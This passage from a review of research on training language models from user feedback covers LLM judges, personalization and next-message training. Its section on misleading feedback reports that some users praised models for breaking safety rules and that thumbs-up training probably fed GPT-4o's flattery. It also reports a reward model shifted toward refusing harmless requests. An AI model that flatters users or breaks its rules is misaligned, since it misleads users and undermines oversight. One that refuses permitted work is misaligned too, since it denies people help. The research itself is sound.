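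An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision resolved the issue. In a separate test, the same model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one. The most informative cases are those where only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, because the judge should prefer that revision.

| | Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | Real feedback, Qwen3-8B |
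|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved without feedback | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved with feedback | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only feedback led to a fix | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the fixed answer in those cases | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead of the 49% and 81% in its tables.)

Less specific feedback also helped with the planted errors. Messages that identified the error but not how to fix it, like our doctor's comment, raised the share of errors resolved by about 6 points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one. Messages that indicated only that something was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10 points.

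Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model that can't find an error when revising an answer will also miss it when judging one. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error without help, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge tended to favor. An LLM judge comparing two visit notes might choose the one with neater headings, even if that note still buried the telephone call.

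### How well the reply holds up

The planted errors are good evidence for both claims. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, so resolving the issue meant correcting a real mistake. People who checked 64 of the altered answers agreed that 92% were wrong. Human annotators also agreed well with the judge about whether a revision had fixed the error, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. When the judge chose the larger model's fixed answer only 55% of the time, it was missing errors that in most cases were certainly there.

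The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. There, a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's feedback, and only one of the two revising models had seen that feedback. A model that reads "add an example" is more likely to add an example than one that doesn't. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that the larger model could follow the feedback, but not that its answers were better. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the judge on these cases (kappa of 0.24 on 63 samples), and the paper calls the measure an approximation.

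This also affects the figures of 34% and 54%. The researchers used the unreliable measure to select cases where the judge should prefer the revision made with feedback, so the selection probably includes cases where the other revision was just as good. A judge that has not seen the user's message may also have good reason to choose the other revision. If the user wanted less detail, for example, the judge could reasonably find the fuller answer more helpful.

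Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, often passed over answers written to suit a user's stated preferences, but chose them more often when it received those preferences as a checklist. However, a judge given a checklist may simply reward the answer that follows it. A better test would be to show both answers, unlabelled, to the user who complained or to others with the same need. Neither side has done this, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison with human annotators. They found it very difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. A doctor comparing two versions of a note about her own patient would find it easier.

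Earlier human judgments give the reply some support. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers judged that revising a summary with a comment fixed the main complaint more often than revising it without one, and improved on the original slightly more often.

The reply doesn't fully explain the poor WildBench results either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised existing answers, but Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new requests, where there is no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook. A judge's bias toward certain styles could still have lowered the scores, but nobody has shown that it did.

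### One user's feedback and everyone else's answers

In one real conversation, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The five-category scheme counts this as a correction, and a model would be right to remove the cheese in response. But training on the revised recipe as a better answer to the original request could teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

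Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of real feedback would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. It classified 47.9% as feedback that would, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its classifications in a sample of 165. More than half of the feedback was therefore unsuitable for training a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer.

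The filter would probably reject our doctor's comment. Under its prompt, it accepts feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information, and treats requests such as "make it shorter" as personal preferences. The note was accurate and complete, so to accept the comment the filter would have to detect that the order of tasks matters to many doctors. It could do that more reliably by checking whether other doctors had made the same complaint than by reading each comment separately.

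Feedback that applies to only one person can still be used to adapt the model to that person. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a language model write a short description of each WildChat user's preferences from their past conversations. When a user had complained, Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, rewrote the answer to address the complaint. The original and rewritten answers formed a preference pair, and training used both the pair and the description of that user's preferences.

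For comparison, they trained the same model on answers rewritten without using the complaint. OpenAI's o3 compared both models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using each user's earlier conversations as context. The model trained on complaints won 52.0% of these comparisons, against 46.3% for the other model and 32.5% for Llama before training. On two standard benchmarks, where the judge had no information about the user, the two trained models scored within about a point of each other (35.2% and 34.7% on AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length). This fits the view that the benefit of feedback is easiest to see when the judge has information about the user.

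Jin and colleagues' method depends heavily on filtering. They used reward models to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original answer, along with other poor examples. Without this step, the gain in the comparison with ChatGPT fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. But if reward model scores tend not to reflect fixes prompted by feedback, the filter may also discard some of the best rewrites.

Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model's to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained without complaints, so their choices can't show how much the complaints contributed. In another experiment, on mathematics, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback came from simulated users.

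### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on a user's next message without first classifying it, rewriting the answer or scoring anything. Their method compares how probable the model finds each token of its answer before and after it reads what the user wrote next:

advantage of a token = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation)

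Suppose the model opened the visit note with "History", which had a probability of 0.60, and the doctor replied that tomorrow's telephone call should come first. With her reply added to the prompt, the probability of opening with "History" drops to 0.15. The advantage is log(0.15 / 0.60), or about −1.39, so training makes that opening less likely. If her reply makes the words about the call slightly more probable, training reinforces them slightly. The method partly solves the credit assignment problem because it can penalise the opening word without penalising the words about the call, provided the model understands the complaint.

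An unrelated next message should have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an e-mail about a project and then asked for 27 × 4, and the advantages for the words in the e-mail were close to zero.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback, and again on 14,000 picked at random.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
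|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, but the model got them from other people's conversations with older chatbots, without any ratings. Choosing conversations that contained feedback clearly helped. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and programming, which suggests the method is less reliable when the model is worse at interpreting the next message.

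The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 200 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's more than 95% of the time. However, Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, and a real user's requests would probably be less consistent.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Some users complain when a model has done the right thing. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 user reactions from WildChat, graded from rejection to satisfaction, and found that people often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. They had another model look for such complaints and correct the labels, which changed only about 572 examples. Without the correction, their smaller reward model preferred justified refusals 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with it.

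The correction also made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is better than a refusal. It was right 72.0% of the time with the correction and 97.0% without it. A few hundred labels thus moved the reward model from favoring compliance too often to favoring refusal too often.

Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for breaking its safety rules to encourage it to continue. Training on such praise would reward the violations, much as thumbs-up clicks probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also deliberately steer a model that keeps learning from them, because their method can't distinguish honest corrections from manipulation.

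### Consent and privacy

People who use WildChat's free service agree to share their logs, but it is less clear how they expect those logs to be used. Jin and colleagues needed to link each person's conversations over time and summarise that person's preferences, which reveals more than any single message. A user might be happy for a correction to improve the model but still object to having a profile written about them.

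The researchers have said little about this. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that any such use of conversations needs transparency, consent and governance, but they don't say what these should involve. Liu and colleagues warn that training on human dialogues could leak private information and amplify bias, and ask others to use their method only for research.

The privacy problem would be harder in a hospital. A doctor who types "No, she's allergic to penicillin, and I need to call her tomorrow" gives the developers a useful correction and a fact about her patient. The doctor may have agreed to let the company learn from her messages, but the patient has not, and may not know the conversation exists. Removing the patient's name would help, though a rare illness or an unusual combination of details could still identify her. The developers could reduce this risk by keeping only a general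 version of the correction, such as "put urgent calls first", but they would lose the context that shows when it applies.
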